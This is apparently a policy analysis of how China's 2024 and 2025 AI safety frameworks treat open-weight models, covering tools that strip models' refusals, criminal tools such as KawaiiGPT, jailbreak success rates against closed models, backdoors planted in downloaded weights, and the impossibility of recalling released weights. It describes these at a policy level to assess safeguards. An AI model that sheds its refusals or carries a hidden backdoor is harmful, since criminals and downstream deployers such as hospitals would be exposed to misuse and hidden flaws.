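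The tests are much weaker evidence about actual crime. The published account gives examples but not the number of questions asked or the share that the altered models answered. It also doesn't say whether experts checked the answers on weapons, and a model that answers can still be wrong. The newspaper didn't compare the answers with what a person could find through a search engine. The lethal dose of a well-known poison, for instance, is in ordinary reference works.

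The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an obvious reason to present the tool as popular and effective.

If the download figures are accurate, the average altered model had about 3,700 downloads. The number of users may differ, because one person can download a model several times and automated systems download models too. Not all users are criminals, since some people want a model without refusals for research or fiction, or because the original refuses harmless requests. Still, the figures show that many people have access to altered models without altering one themselves. A criminal who downloads one has not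 trained a malicious model, so the claim in Framework 2.0 may be too narrow if "train" is meant literally.

### KawaiiGPT

CAICT gives a more direct example of a criminal tool in a slide presentation of its findings. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates part of the presentation. According to one slide, KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools spread on GitHub in September 2025, and users could install them on a Linux computer in under five minutes. The full report makes the general argument about misuse of open models but does not mention KawaiiGPT.

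The example shows that criminal AI tools were easy to get, but it is poor evidence for the claim about malicious models. The five minutes is the time it takes to install the tool, and the slide doesn't give the number of users or victims. GitHub hosts program code, so a tool's presence there doesn't show that it contains an open-weight model. The tool might run an open model on the user's computer or send the user's requests to a company's online service, in which case the company could still detect and block them. ChinAI does not identify the model that KawaiiGPT uses.

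Ding also quotes an analysis of KawaiiGPT and a similar product, WormGPT 4, which acknowledges that they help low-level hackers but remarks on "just how technically underwhelming they are". This is compatible with CAICT's emphasis on how easy KawaiiGPT is to obtain. A tool that makes thousands of mediocre phishing attempts easier could still cause considerable losses, even if it contributes nothing to a sophisticated attack.

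### The marginal-risk objection

Defenders of open models can accept all of this evidence and still object that it answers the wrong question. Criminals already have search engines, older open models and closed models that they can sometimes trick. What matters for a decision about release is the marginal risk, or the harm that a new set of open weights adds:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

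The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) takes this approach in *Public Safety*, its chapter on powerful models with widely available weights. The chapter considers marginal benefits as well as risks, and notes that both may change as AI develops.

Suppose 1,000 people want to commit online fraud, and 600 of them could do so with existing tools. A company then releases an open model, and 650 succeed, all using the new model because it is the most convenient. A count of crimes involving the model would give 650, but the release added only 50. The number of altered models or downloads therefore cannot measure marginal risk, even if every download were by a criminal.

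The objection is weaker for a series of releases. If four more models each add 50 successful fraudsters, every developer can truthfully say its own model made little difference, even though the total has risen from 600 to 850. By the last release, the earlier open models have become part of the "existing tools". A developer deciding about one model may reasonably look at the 50 fraudsters it adds, but a regulator writing rules for all the models should look at the combined 250. Framework 2.0 takes the regulator's perspective, at least in Sheehan and Singer's paraphrase, because its claim is about open-source foundation models as a group.

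Closed models are an important part of the comparison, since their safeguards fail too. In its second update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half of the time when they had 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.07

That is about 7% per attempt, so an attacker would usually fail, and each failure would give the provider a chance to notice and close the account. An altered open model may produce no such failures. The 50% figure applies to skilled attackers, while the Financial Times points out that people with little expertise can use the altered open models available online. Open weights therefore probably help unskilled criminals most, though they are also less able to do serious damage with the answers.

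How much open models help criminals also depends on the crime. When the text itself is the harm, as with the child abuse stories in the Financial Times tests, a model's refusal may be the main obstacle to producing it. For fraud, a model that doesn't refuse saves time, but the criminal still needs victims and a way to receive the money. A biological or chemical weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The potential harm is far greater, so even a small increase in the chance of success could matter, but nobody has a reliable figure for that increase. CAICT acknowledges that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate.

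A good test of marginal risk would compare how well similar people do the same task with a search engine, a closed model with its safeguards on, or an altered open model. The difference in their results would show what the open model added. Neither the Financial Times tests nor CAICT's example includes such a comparison. They support the claim that open weights make it easier to get a model that helps with crime, but they don't show how much more crime results.

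The answer could also change quickly as open models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* update puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and the Financial Times gives a historical gap of six to 12 months. According to the newspaper, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the historical gap holds, an open model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. Software companies can use that time to fix the vulnerabilities that Mythos found, which would reduce the added risk. But an open model as capable as Mythos could find new ones, and tests on Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, reveal little about what criminals could do with such a model.

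## Does either version deal with weights that cannot be recalled?

Framework 1.0 has no clause on companies being unable to recall weights once they have published them. It is less clear whether Framework 2.0 has one, because the summaries by Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs and SESEC mention no such clause but do not cover everything in the text. Both versions recommend ways to reverse, limit or stop what an AI system does, but most of these work only if someone responsible still controls the running model.

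### Why developers cannot undo a release

A company that regrets publishing a model can delete the files from its own website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. This stops new downloads from those pages, but it doesn't remove copies on other people's computers or on other websites. Derivative models also survive, since their weights are separate files that other people hold. CFG describes open-weight models as having "no undo button" because copying is easy and exact, so one remaining copy is enough to put the model back into circulation.

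CFG notes that misuse can spread almost immediately after a release, so the company has little time to change its mind. It also cannot switch the copies off remotely, because the weights are numbers in a file that a computer can run without contacting the developer.

Repairs are difficult for the same reason. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a model with a serious flaw. If the developer hosts the model, it patches one system and all 1,000 get the repaired version. If each organisation has downloaded its own copy, the developer can only publish a new version and ask them to install it. If 300 do so, 700 copies keep the flaw, and attackers may learn from the published repair what to look for in them.

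Some of the 700 may have good reasons for the delay. A firm that has fine-tuned its copy would lose its own changes if it swapped in the new file. It has to fine-tune the new version, or try adding its old changes to the new weights, and then test the result again. Other users don't want the repair. A fraudster, for example, will keep the old copy if the flaw is that the model too readily helps with fraud.

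### What the two texts contain

In Framework 1.0, TC260 did not discuss what happens after an owner deliberately releases a model's weights. The nearest clauses deal with other ways that weights leave the developer's control. Clause 3.1.1(d) covers the theft of a model's parameters, which are then as hard to recover as published ones, and clause 3.2.4(c) includes AI that replicates itself.

The general principle of "agile governance" in clause 1.2 also fits open weights badly. TC260 promises to follow how risks evolve and adjust its measures swiftly. This is reasonable for an online service, where the provider can make a change for every user if a regulator demands it. But new rules don't alter the copies of open weights that people already have. Waiting to see which risks appear is therefore much riskier with open weights, because some responses are no longer available by then.

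For Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer write that the risks of open models "include" the spread of defects and the training of malicious models, which leaves room for others. They call the document the first authoritative discussion by the Chinese government of risks from open weights. Two passages in their account imply the problem of recall without stating it:

- The warning that defects spread and grow downstream makes most sense if the original developer can't repair every copy. Otherwise one update would stop the spread.
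- The phrase "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", from the warning about weapons, could describe knowledge in published weights that nobody can take back. This is weaker evidence, because the quoted parts of that warning don't mention open models.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, according to CFG. It encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

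### Measures that depend on control of the running model

A deployer is an organisation that runs a model in a product or service. Hosting platforms are either download sites, which store the model's files, or cloud companies, which run the model on their own computers for customers. Once the weights are public, the original developer can apply the measures below only to copies it runs itself.

| Measure | Where it appears | Who else could still apply it to an open-weight model |
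|---|---|---|
| Reverting to an earlier version | 1.0, clause 6.1(f); 2.0, according to Geopolitechs | The deployer, or a cloud company for copies it manages |
| Ending a service on misuse | 1.0, clause 6.2(i) | The deployer or a cloud company, for its own customers |
| Cutting features open to abuse | 1.0, clause 4.2.2(a) | The deployer, within its own product |
| Tracing end use | 1.0, clause 4.2.2(b) | The deployer, and to some extent a cloud company |
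| Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer | The deployer, or a cloud company for copies it runs |

For a private copy on someone's own computer, the answer in every row is nobody except the user.

Under clause 6.1(f), developers should make sure that commercial versions of their products can revert to earlier ones. Geopolitechs reports that Framework 2.0 also includes a rollback mechanism among its research and development measures. A developer can roll back a model freely before releasing its weights. After release, it can put an older version back on its download page, but each deployer decides which version its product runs. Open weights have one advantage for deployers, who can keep an old version as long as they like, whereas a company that hosts a closed model may retire it. But criminals can also go back to an older version that refuses fewer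 requests.

Under clause 6.2(i), service providers should reserve the right in their contracts to take corrective measures or end a service early when they detect misuse. A developer that only publishes weights has no service to end. Its licence can forbid certain uses, but Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, notes that such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. A deployer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but the customer can then download the same weights and carry on.

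In clause 4.2.2(a), TC260 recommends removing features that people might abuse and limiting a service to what its users need. The firm with the medical assistant could restrict it to medical questions and stop it from sending messages. TC260 also says AI systems should not provide services beyond their "preset scope". That suits a finished product, but a foundation model is meant for many uses, so it has no obvious scope to preset. The limits are also built into the product rather than the weights. NTIA similarly notes that moderating the data sent to a model does not work reliably when the weights are public.

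Clause 4.2.2(b) is about tracing what people use AI systems for, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. A download site can count downloads, but the count doesn't show what anyone does with the model. A deployer can keep records of how people use its product, and logging and watermarking, which Geopolitechs lists among Framework 2.0's measures for the operation stage, could both help with this. Stanford CRFM (2024), the university's research centre on foundation models, states that the downstream use of open models "cannot be monitored or moderated". That is too strong as a general statement, but it is true of private copies, and a group trying to build a weapon has every reason to run the model privately.

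The last two clauses are the only technical countermeasures that Framework 1.0's closing table lists for criminal activity and for dual-use technology, and neither gives the developer any control over a private copy after release.

Framework 2.0 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", as Sheehan and Singer report. Presumably, a circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses some limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once. A deployer can build both around an open-weight model, because it controls the software that passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs. But a hospital, for example, could use these controls to stop only its own system, not other copies of the model.

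A developer could try to build a well-meant backdoor into the weights by training the model to stop responding when it reads a secret phrase. The developer would still have to get the phrase to every running copy, and users could remove the behaviour with further training. Anyone who discovered the phrase could also use it to shut down a hospital's assistant.

The emergency measures address the risk that humans lose control of AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sees the framework's core objective changing from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control (China Daily, 2025). Open weights raise the separate question of which humans have control. A model on a fraudster's laptop may do exactly what the fraudster wants, while its developer and regulators cannot control it.

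Some clauses of Framework 1.0 work just as well with open weights because they are addressed to the organisation that uses the system. Clause 4.2.4(b) calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Under clauses 6.3(h) and (i), users in these sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A power company using a downloaded model can do all of this without the developer's help.

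### Can platforms and deployers take over?

One reply to these problems is that an open release moves control to other companies rather than ending it. Many people use open models through products run by other companies, which can install fixes, block harmful requests and close accounts. In April 2024, GitHub and the non-profit Partnership on AI held a workshop on safeguards for open foundation models and how to divide responsibilities along the chain from developer to user.

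Framework 1.0 offers some support for this approach. In clause 5.1, TC260 recommends requirements for AI adoption by specific users and in specific scenarios, which authorities could direct at deployers. Under clause 6.2(f), service providers should monitor risks in real time. In clause 5.7, TC260 also recommends a system for developers and providers to share information about vulnerabilities, which could help warn the 700 organisations that still have the flawed model.

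TC260 gave less thought to platforms as a point of control. Clause 4.1.3(b) covers platforms "where multiple AI models or systems congregate", which fits Hugging Face. But the clause is meant to stop attacks on a platform from affecting the models there, and it does not call for platforms to remove dangerous models. Removal would be a large job in any case, since Hugging Face has more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to CFG's July 2025 report.

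China also has rules that apply to deployers. Its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services cover both open and closed models, according to CFG, though they focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 1 November. According to the introduction to the English translation on a Georgetown University research centre's website, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

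Even perfect enforcement would leave two gaps. To continue the invented example, suppose that deployers in China run 400 of the 700 flawed copies, deployers abroad run 200, and individuals keep the other 100 for private use. If Chinese regulators persuaded every deployer in the country to install the repair, the number of flawed copies would fall to:

700 − 400 = 300

That would be a considerable improvement, and it is a good reason to work through deployers when a defect is accidental. Most deployers don't want their products to fail, so they have an interest in cooperating.

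The approach is much less useful against crime, because criminals can choose to be among the 100 private users. Rules for services don't naturally cover someone who runs a model alone and offers no service. Cloud companies can help only with the larger models, and CFG found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

The 200 copies abroad are outside China's jurisdiction. A Chinese regulator can't order a foreign company to update its product or a foreign website to delete a mirror, and CFG finds no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. The developer's licence may apply abroad on paper, but it can achieve little in practice. CFG cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. A Chinese developer would have the same difficulty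 with a user in another country. Clause 4.1.2(f) of Framework 1.0, on export controls, might restrict what a company publishes, but it cannot bring back files already abroad.

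## What safeguards does each version recommend, and do they fit the risks?

Framework 1.0 contains several safeguards that would help with open models, but its closing table mostly pairs the relevant risks with weaker safeguards. Framework 2.0 adds a countermeasure that explicitly mentions open-source models, but it addresses inherited defects much better than criminal misuse.

### The pairings in Framework 1.0

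These are the countermeasures that TC260 lists for the risks most relevant to open models:

| Risk | Countermeasures listed | What they involve | Fit with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws passed on through model reuse, 3.2.1(e) | 4.2.1(a) and (b) | Protecting a running model from tampering; guarding sensitive data in its outputs | Poor, because neither examines the base model |
| Flaws and backdoors in tools and platforms, 3.1.3(a) | 4.1.3(a) and (b) | Disclosing a product's abilities and risks; protecting platforms that host many models | Partial, because developers can disclose only the flaws they know about |
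| Cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | 4.2.1(a) | Protecting a running model from tampering | Poor, because the attacker can use a private copy |
| Crime, 3.2.2(b), and dual-use technology, 3.2.2(c) | 4.2.2(a) and (b) | Cutting features open to abuse; tracing end use | Only where someone other than the criminal runs the model |

The first row matters most for defect propagation. Clause 4.2.1(a) is about preventing interference with a model "during operation". The firm with the medical assistant could follow it by securing its servers so that attackers can't alter the model there. But if the model already had a backdoor when the firm downloaded it, securing the servers would not remove the backdoor.

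Clause 4.2.1(b) is a little more useful. It calls for a safeguard that keeps a system within the law when it outputs sensitive personal information or important data. Such a safeguard could stop the assistant from leaking patient records, whether a backdoor, a bad prompt or an ordinary mistake caused the leak, but it would not catch a wrong dose.

The pairing for cyberattacks is odder still. A criminal who uses AI to write malicious code doesn't need to tamper with anyone else's model, so protecting models from tampering does little to stop him. If "interfered" is read generously to include tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules, the countermeasure would be useful for a model behind an online service, but a criminal with a private copy can leave the protection out.

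Much of this results from the table's layout. Chapter 4 has a subsection of countermeasures for each group of risks, and the table lists only countermeasures from that subsection next to each risk, even if one from another subsection also fits. The cyberspace group has five risks but only two countermeasures, so 4.2.1(a) is the only countermeasure listed for three quite different problems: harmful content, fakes that defeat identity checks, and cyberattacks.

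The column for governance measures has a similar problem. TC260 lists supply-chain security and sharing threat information only for the risks from AI systems, such as flawed toolkits. It classes model reuse as an application risk, so the table gives the general measures for that class, including tiered management of AI applications, traceability of AI services and the training of specialists. A company that looked up model reuse in the table would therefore find no mention of the supply chain, even though a downloaded base model is part of it.

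### Better remedies elsewhere in the 2024 text

The best time to deal with an inherited flaw is before the base model's release. In the earlier invented example, one repair then would have prevented all 360 flawed products. Several clauses of Framework 1.0 could help developers do this. Under 4.1.1(b), they should remove as many security flaws as possible, and under 6.1(c), they should secure their training environment, which makes it harder for an intruder to plant a backdoor.

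Clauses 6.1(g) to (j) describe a testing procedure:

1. Developers regularly test for safety and security. They first define the scope of the tests and build varied test data for "all kinds of application scenarios".
2. They set clear rules for manual, automated or mixed testing, and use sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a failure does no damage.
3. They evaluate how well the product tolerates outside interference, and tell service providers and users about its scope, the precautions to take and any prohibited uses.
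4. They write a detailed report on the problems found and propose improvements.

This advice is sensible, but it suits finished products better than base models. The medical firm can list the situations in which doctors will use its assistant, but the base model's developer can't test for every scenario because it can't foresee all the products others will build from the model.

The procedure also has no pass mark, and TC260 does not say that developers should share their test reports with the people who build on their models. The notice to service providers covers what the product is for, which is much less useful than a test report to someone deciding whether to fine-tune the model. For example, a firm would want to know which kinds of backdoor the developer looked for, so that it could look for the others itself.

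Clause 4.1.3(d) covers the supply chain. TC260 advises tracking vulnerabilities in software and hardware and repairing them promptly. Its list of things to check includes chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, but not pretrained models. One could count a model as software, but the usual method of tracking published vulnerabilities and installing repairs works badly for model weights, because a flaw in them may have no known location or repair. In the closing table, this clause appears only next to the risk that foreign export restrictions will disrupt China's supplies, so it may be meant more to address shortages than hidden flaws.

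Clause 6.2(e) is the only one of these that explicitly covers models inside other models. Under it, service providers should review developers' responsibility statements to ensure that the chain of responsibility reaches "any recursively employed AI models". The medical assistant's provider would have to find out which base model the assistant came from, who made that model, and whether anyone altered it in between.

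Tracing a model's origin would help against the kind of attack ProjectDiscovery demonstrated, in which someone backdoors a copy of a clean model. A firm can calculate a digital fingerprint of its downloaded file, a short code that changes if the contents do, and compare it with one the original developer has published. This check takes little effort, but it can't reveal a flaw in the original model. TC260 does not mention the check.

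Responsibility is harder to trace than files, because common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, disclaim liability for what the software does. A service provider could follow 6.2(e) fully and find that the chain ends at a developer who has declined responsibility. The clause would still be useful, because the provider would then know it has to do its own tests.

### What Framework 2.0 adds

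According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0's technical countermeasure for open-source risks is a single sentence calling for "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models" to be "strengthened".

This fits inherited flaws better than anything the 2024 table lists for them, since it is at least about the models the flaws come from. But the sentence specifies no assessor, method, date or consequence for a bad result. The word "strengthened" also implies that some assessment is already taking place.

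Suppose that the medical firm asked the base model and its own assistant the same 500 safety questions. The base model fails 20 of them and the assistant fails 35, with 12 failures in common. Then:

- 12 flaws passed from the base model to the assistant;
- 20 − 12 = 8 flaws disappeared during fine-tuning;
- 35 − 12 = 23 failures are new.

A strict assessment of propagation would show that 12 of the 20 flaws, or 60%, survived. The base model's developer could repeat the test on several derivative models to estimate how far a flaw will spread. The firm should worry more about the 23 new failures, which no test of the base model could have found. CFG cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A good assessment would therefore test both models and include questions outside the product's subject.

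Other parts of Framework 2.0 may fill some of the gaps. Geopolitechs lists open-source and supply-chain security, evaluation systems and shared risk databases among the governance measures. A shared database could be particularly helpful, because firms that use the same base model would learn of flaws that others had found. Earlier versions of all these measures appear in clauses 5.1, 5.5 and 5.7 of the 2024 text, and a summary can't show how much more detailed the new versions are. Sheehan and Singer single out the call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", but in clause 5.1 TC260 had already proposed a testing and assessment system based on risk levels.

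The life-cycle guidelines add checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools at the deployment stage, as Geopolitechs reports. This is also the right stage for checking a downloaded model, since the deployer is the last to handle it before the public does. It is unclear whether "tools" includes models, but if it does, the kind of check matters a great deal. CFG describes a commercial scanner, Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for threats such as backdoors in a model's structure and attacks that start when the model runs. Hugging Face uses it, and it has helped to identify vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models, which is good evidence that routine scans are worthwhile. A backdoor trained into the weights is harder to find, for the reasons given earlier, so a model that passes the scan may still contain one.

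### Excluding weapons data

Framework 2.0 recommends that developers "ensure exclusion" of sensitive training data about missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Clause 4.1.2(c) of Framework 1.0 already recommended this in almost the same words. Sheehan and Singer discuss the measure in their section on what changed in 2025, so a reader could easily mistake it for a new one.

The measure seems to address a different risk in 2025. In the 2024 table, TC260 lists clause 4.1.2(c) against improper or poisoned training data and against data leaks, but not against the misuse of dual-use technology, because that risk is in another group. Sheehan and Singer present the 2025 measure as a countermeasure to the spread of weapons knowledge, a risk it fits far better. If the 2025 table also pairs the measure with that risk, this is a real improvement, although the measure itself is old.

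Filtering dangerous material out of the training data matters for open models because it is one of the few safeguards that a user can't easily switch off. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it facts it never learned. A criminal would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more skill than running a free tool to remove refusals. Someone who already has good weapons data also needs the model less.

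The measure still has limits. Much of the chemistry and biology relevant to weapons is also in ordinary textbooks, and a developer who removed all of it would have a poor model for students and drug researchers. Sheehan and Singer take the 2025 warning to mean that some dual-use knowledge inevitably gets in. If so, developers can't fully "ensure" its exclusion, and the realistic aim is to leave out the most dangerous details.

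It also does little to prevent everyday crime. Phishing emails look much like genuine bank messages, and malicious code uses the same programming languages as other code, so no developer could remove the knowledge behind either without ruining the model for normal work.

CFG discusses "machine unlearning" for models that have already learned something dangerous. Developers try to erase particular knowledge or behaviour after training, which would cost less than training again from scratch. CFG describes the method as promising but says it is unclear whether the knowledge stays erased when someone deliberately retrains the model, which a person with the weights can do.

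### Which measures still work after release?

The next table lists the main safeguards from both versions. The Framework 2.0 entries come from Sheehan and Singer, except for the checks on third-party tools, which come from Geopolitechs. Chapter 4 of Framework 1.0 directs its countermeasures at developers, service providers and users together, so for those clauses the table lists the actor best placed to apply them.

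| Measure | Actor | Stage | Risk addressed | Does it still work after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding weapons data (1.0, 4.1.2(c); 2.0) | Base model developer | Before training | Weapons knowledge | Largely, unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Removing flaws (1.0, 4.1.1(b)) | Base model developer | Development | Inherited defects | Yes, for the flaws removed, unless later changes bring them back |
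| Safety tests (1.0, 6.1(g) to (j)) | Developer | Development, then regularly | Defects and weak refusals | Results hold for the published file; altered copies need new tests |
| Assessing the spread of flaws (2.0) | Not stated | Not stated | Inherited defects | It can warn users but can't repair their copies |
| Tracing responsibility for reused models (1.0, 6.2(e)) | Service provider | Before offering a service | Inherited defects | Yes, if the developers left adequate records |
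| Tracking supply-chain flaws (1.0, 4.1.3(d)) | Developer or deployer | Throughout | Software vulnerabilities | Yes, for those who install the repairs |
| Checking third-party tools (2.0) | Deployer | Deployment | Software vulnerabilities | Yes, each deployer can do its own checks |
| Protecting the running model and its outputs (1.0, 4.2.1) | Deployer | Operation | Defects, data leaks, cyberattacks | Only on systems whose operators want it |
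| Limiting features and tracing end use (1.0, 4.2.2) | Deployer | Operation | Crime and weapons | Not on private copies |

Measures that a developer applies before release stay with the weights, while those at the bottom of the table work only if the operator chooses to use them. That leaves the first and third rows as safeguards against criminal misuse, and the third helps only if the developer acts on a bad result.

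For open weights, protection against tampering, as in 4.2.1(a), would have to be built into the weights themselves, because the person tampering may be the user. CFG describes two ways to do this but stresses that both are at an early stage. TAR trains a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. Deep-Lock encrypts the parameters so that only people with a key can modify the model. Encryption also removes part of the appeal of open weights, since other people can't freely adapt a locked model.

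### Is there a test that a model must pass before release?

Framework 1.0 sets no test, threshold or condition for publishing weights. Three clauses come near to one.

The closest safeguard is 6.1(e), which recommends that developers evaluate whether a product is ready, given the legal and risk management requirements of its "target markets". A company selling a medical assistant in two countries can check the requirements of both, but a company that posts model weights on a public website has no obvious target market, because anyone who can reach the site can download them. The clause could be read strictly, as calling for a check against every country's rules, or as covering only the places where the company does business.

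In clause 5.1, TC260 proposes registering systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. It says these systems should have safety protection throughout their life cycle, including deployment, use and maintenance. The developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee this for copies that other people run. If the clause is taken literally, no open-weight model above the threshold could comply, which is hard to reconcile with TC260's support for open source in clause 5.5. TC260 probably had online services in mind.

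Clause 4.1.2(f), on export controls, is the only one of the three that could make releasing a model abroad illegal, but a company could comply with it and still release a model with many flaws.

Sheehan and Singer, SESEC, and Geopolitechs do not report any release condition in Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer write that the countermeasure to open-source risks is "simply" to strengthen assessment, so the technical countermeasures are unlikely to include a release condition. The governance measures or the life-cycle guidelines could still contain one.

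### How would risk grading apply to a model with no fixed use?

A release condition could in principle use Framework 2.0's five-level risk scale, for instance by requiring models at the top level to stay closed. But someone would have to grade each model before knowing how people will use it.

Suppose that a standard scored each of the three factors from 1 to 5, took the average and rounded it to the nearest level. This rule is invented, as are the scores. A capable open-weight model gets 4 for its level of intelligence wherever it runs, and the other two scores depend on the use:

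| Use | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shop's chat assistant | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | Moderate |
| Diagnosis in a national hospital system | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | Major |
| Worst plausible use | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | Extremely serious |

The same file can therefore be rated anywhere from the second level to the fifth. The rating also depends on how the scores are combined. If the highest score decided the level, the shop's assistant would be rated a major risk, just like the hospital system.

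To be cautious, a regulator could grade each model by its worst plausible use. But almost any general model would then rate high on scenario and scale, and only the level of intelligence would separate one from another. The grade would in effect become a capability threshold, similar to the one TC260 left without a number in 2024. Grading by the most common use would understate the risk, because most people use chat models for harmless things and a few criminals would hardly affect the result.

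The third option is to grade each application separately instead of grading the model. This seems to be the direction of the planned national standard, which SESEC calls "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". This approach works well for hospitals and power companies, which know what they use a model for and have reason to be honest about it, but it misses fraudsters, who won't grade their own operations.

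Scale also creates a timing problem. A new model has no users, so it scores low on scale at release. If it becomes popular, its score rises, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. It would be more workable for the developer to grade the model's abilities before release and for each application to get a separate grade. Nothing in the accounts of Framework 2.0 rules this out.

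### Is the 2025 countermeasure "unsatisfying"?

Sheehan and Singer describe the technical mitigations for open-source risks as "unsatisfying" because they only call for stronger assessment. They still consider the acknowledgment of these risks a significant development.

One could reply that test methods don't belong in a framework, and that one sentence about assessment is enough to give the standards writers a mandate. OhmyNews, writing about the 2026 version, describes the framework as leading to national standards, then to rules for each industry and finally to companies' own practices. Sheehan and Singer themselves believe that China's AI policy community is relying on standards and evaluations, which experts can revise frequently, to avoid heavier regulation.

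The reply is persuasive about method, because readers shouldn't expect a document that covers nearly thirty risks to specify how many questions a test needs or which triggers to try. But it is hard to reconcile with Geopolitechs' claim that Framework 2.0 is an "instruction manual", since a manual would normally explain to developers how to do the assessment.

It is less persuasive about what should happen when a model does badly on the tests. Somebody has to decide whether the company may still publish it, and a technical committee can't easily settle that in a testing standard. Blocking a release would cost companies such as Alibaba money and conflict with the government's general support for open-source models. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature everywhere, and say China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier AI risks. Standards writers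 may therefore lack reliable tests for some of the risks.

The criticism is strongest for crime. Framework 2.0 warns about both inherited defects and malicious models, but the quoted countermeasure addresses only inherited defects. A fraudster could still build an effective model from a base model with no security flaws. The assessment would be relevant to crime only if the drafters count easily removed refusals as a security flaw. Testers could then measure how much time and money it takes to remove a model's safeguards, and it would be sensible for a future standard to include this test.

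### A proposal for tiered release

CFG published a more definite approach in July 2025, two months before Framework 2.0. Under its proposal, how openly a developer may release a model depends on how well the developer can show that the release is safe. AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers would then choose between several forms of access:

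- Most models could stay fully open, because their risks are low.
- A model above the threshold but with clear scientific value could go to vetted researchers only. CFG compares this to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which check who gets access and how they protect the data.
- Other users could work with a model in a sandbox without receiving its weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

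CFG's proposal differs from Framework 1.0 mainly in that test results would affect the release. Under 6.1(j), a developer writes a report and proposes improvements, but may publish the weights anyway. CFG would instead move a model with bad results to a more restricted tier. This fits the irreversibility of release much better, because the decision comes before the weights are published. It also addresses crime, since a fraudster couldn't simply download a restricted model's weights.

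CFG also doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and it admits that the testing methods need urgent work. Vetted access can fail, since a single researcher who leaks the weights makes the model as hard to recall as one released openly. The tiers also need wide adoption. CFG points out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another freely publishes one with similar abilities. If only Chinese or only American developers followed the tiers, criminals would use the other country's models.

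Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, has tried something similar on its own initiative. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, it planned to hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks in 2026 to finish work meant to limit the model's use in cyberattacks while keeping it useful for defence. It reserved the most sensitive attack capabilities for verified users. The site describes this as the first time a Chinese developer had cited safety as a reason for delaying a release, and doesn't connect it to either framework. Verification can control access to Zhipu's own service, but once the weights are public, the only remaining safeguards are any protections the company built into them during the delay.

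## Why did the 2025 version say more about open-source risks?

The drafters attribute the change to AI advancing faster than they expected, partly because efficient open-source models made it easier to deploy. Sheehan and Singer add that Chinese companies were releasing such models in large numbers. Both explanations are plausible, but open source was only one of several subjects that got more space in 2025.

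### Open source as protection against export restrictions

In 2024, TC260's interest in open source was mainly about supply. TC260 warns in clause 3.1.3(c) of Framework 1.0 that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software and tools. The clause doesn't name them, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

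In clause 5.5, the matching governance measure, TC260 recommends sharing knowledge about AI, releasing AI technologies as open source, and jointly developing chips, software and frameworks (code libraries for building models). It also wants the industry to build an "open ecosystem" with a wider range of suppliers.

Suppose a Chinese hospital depends on a foreign company's online model. If that company's government orders it to stop serving China, the hospital loses access the same day. If the hospital has instead downloaded an open-weight model, the order can block future versions, but the hospital keeps the copy it has. Nobody can recall published weights, which helps a hospital that fears losing its supplier but is a serious problem when a fraudster has them. TC260 did not discuss this trade-off in 2024.

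Open source helps much less with chips. A company can share a chip's design, but somebody still has to manufacture it, and a downloaded model is useless without hardware to run it on. Small, efficient models reduce the problem because they need fewer or cheaper chips. A country under export restrictions therefore has a particular reason to want the kind of model Framework 2.0 later described as lowering the barrier to deployment.

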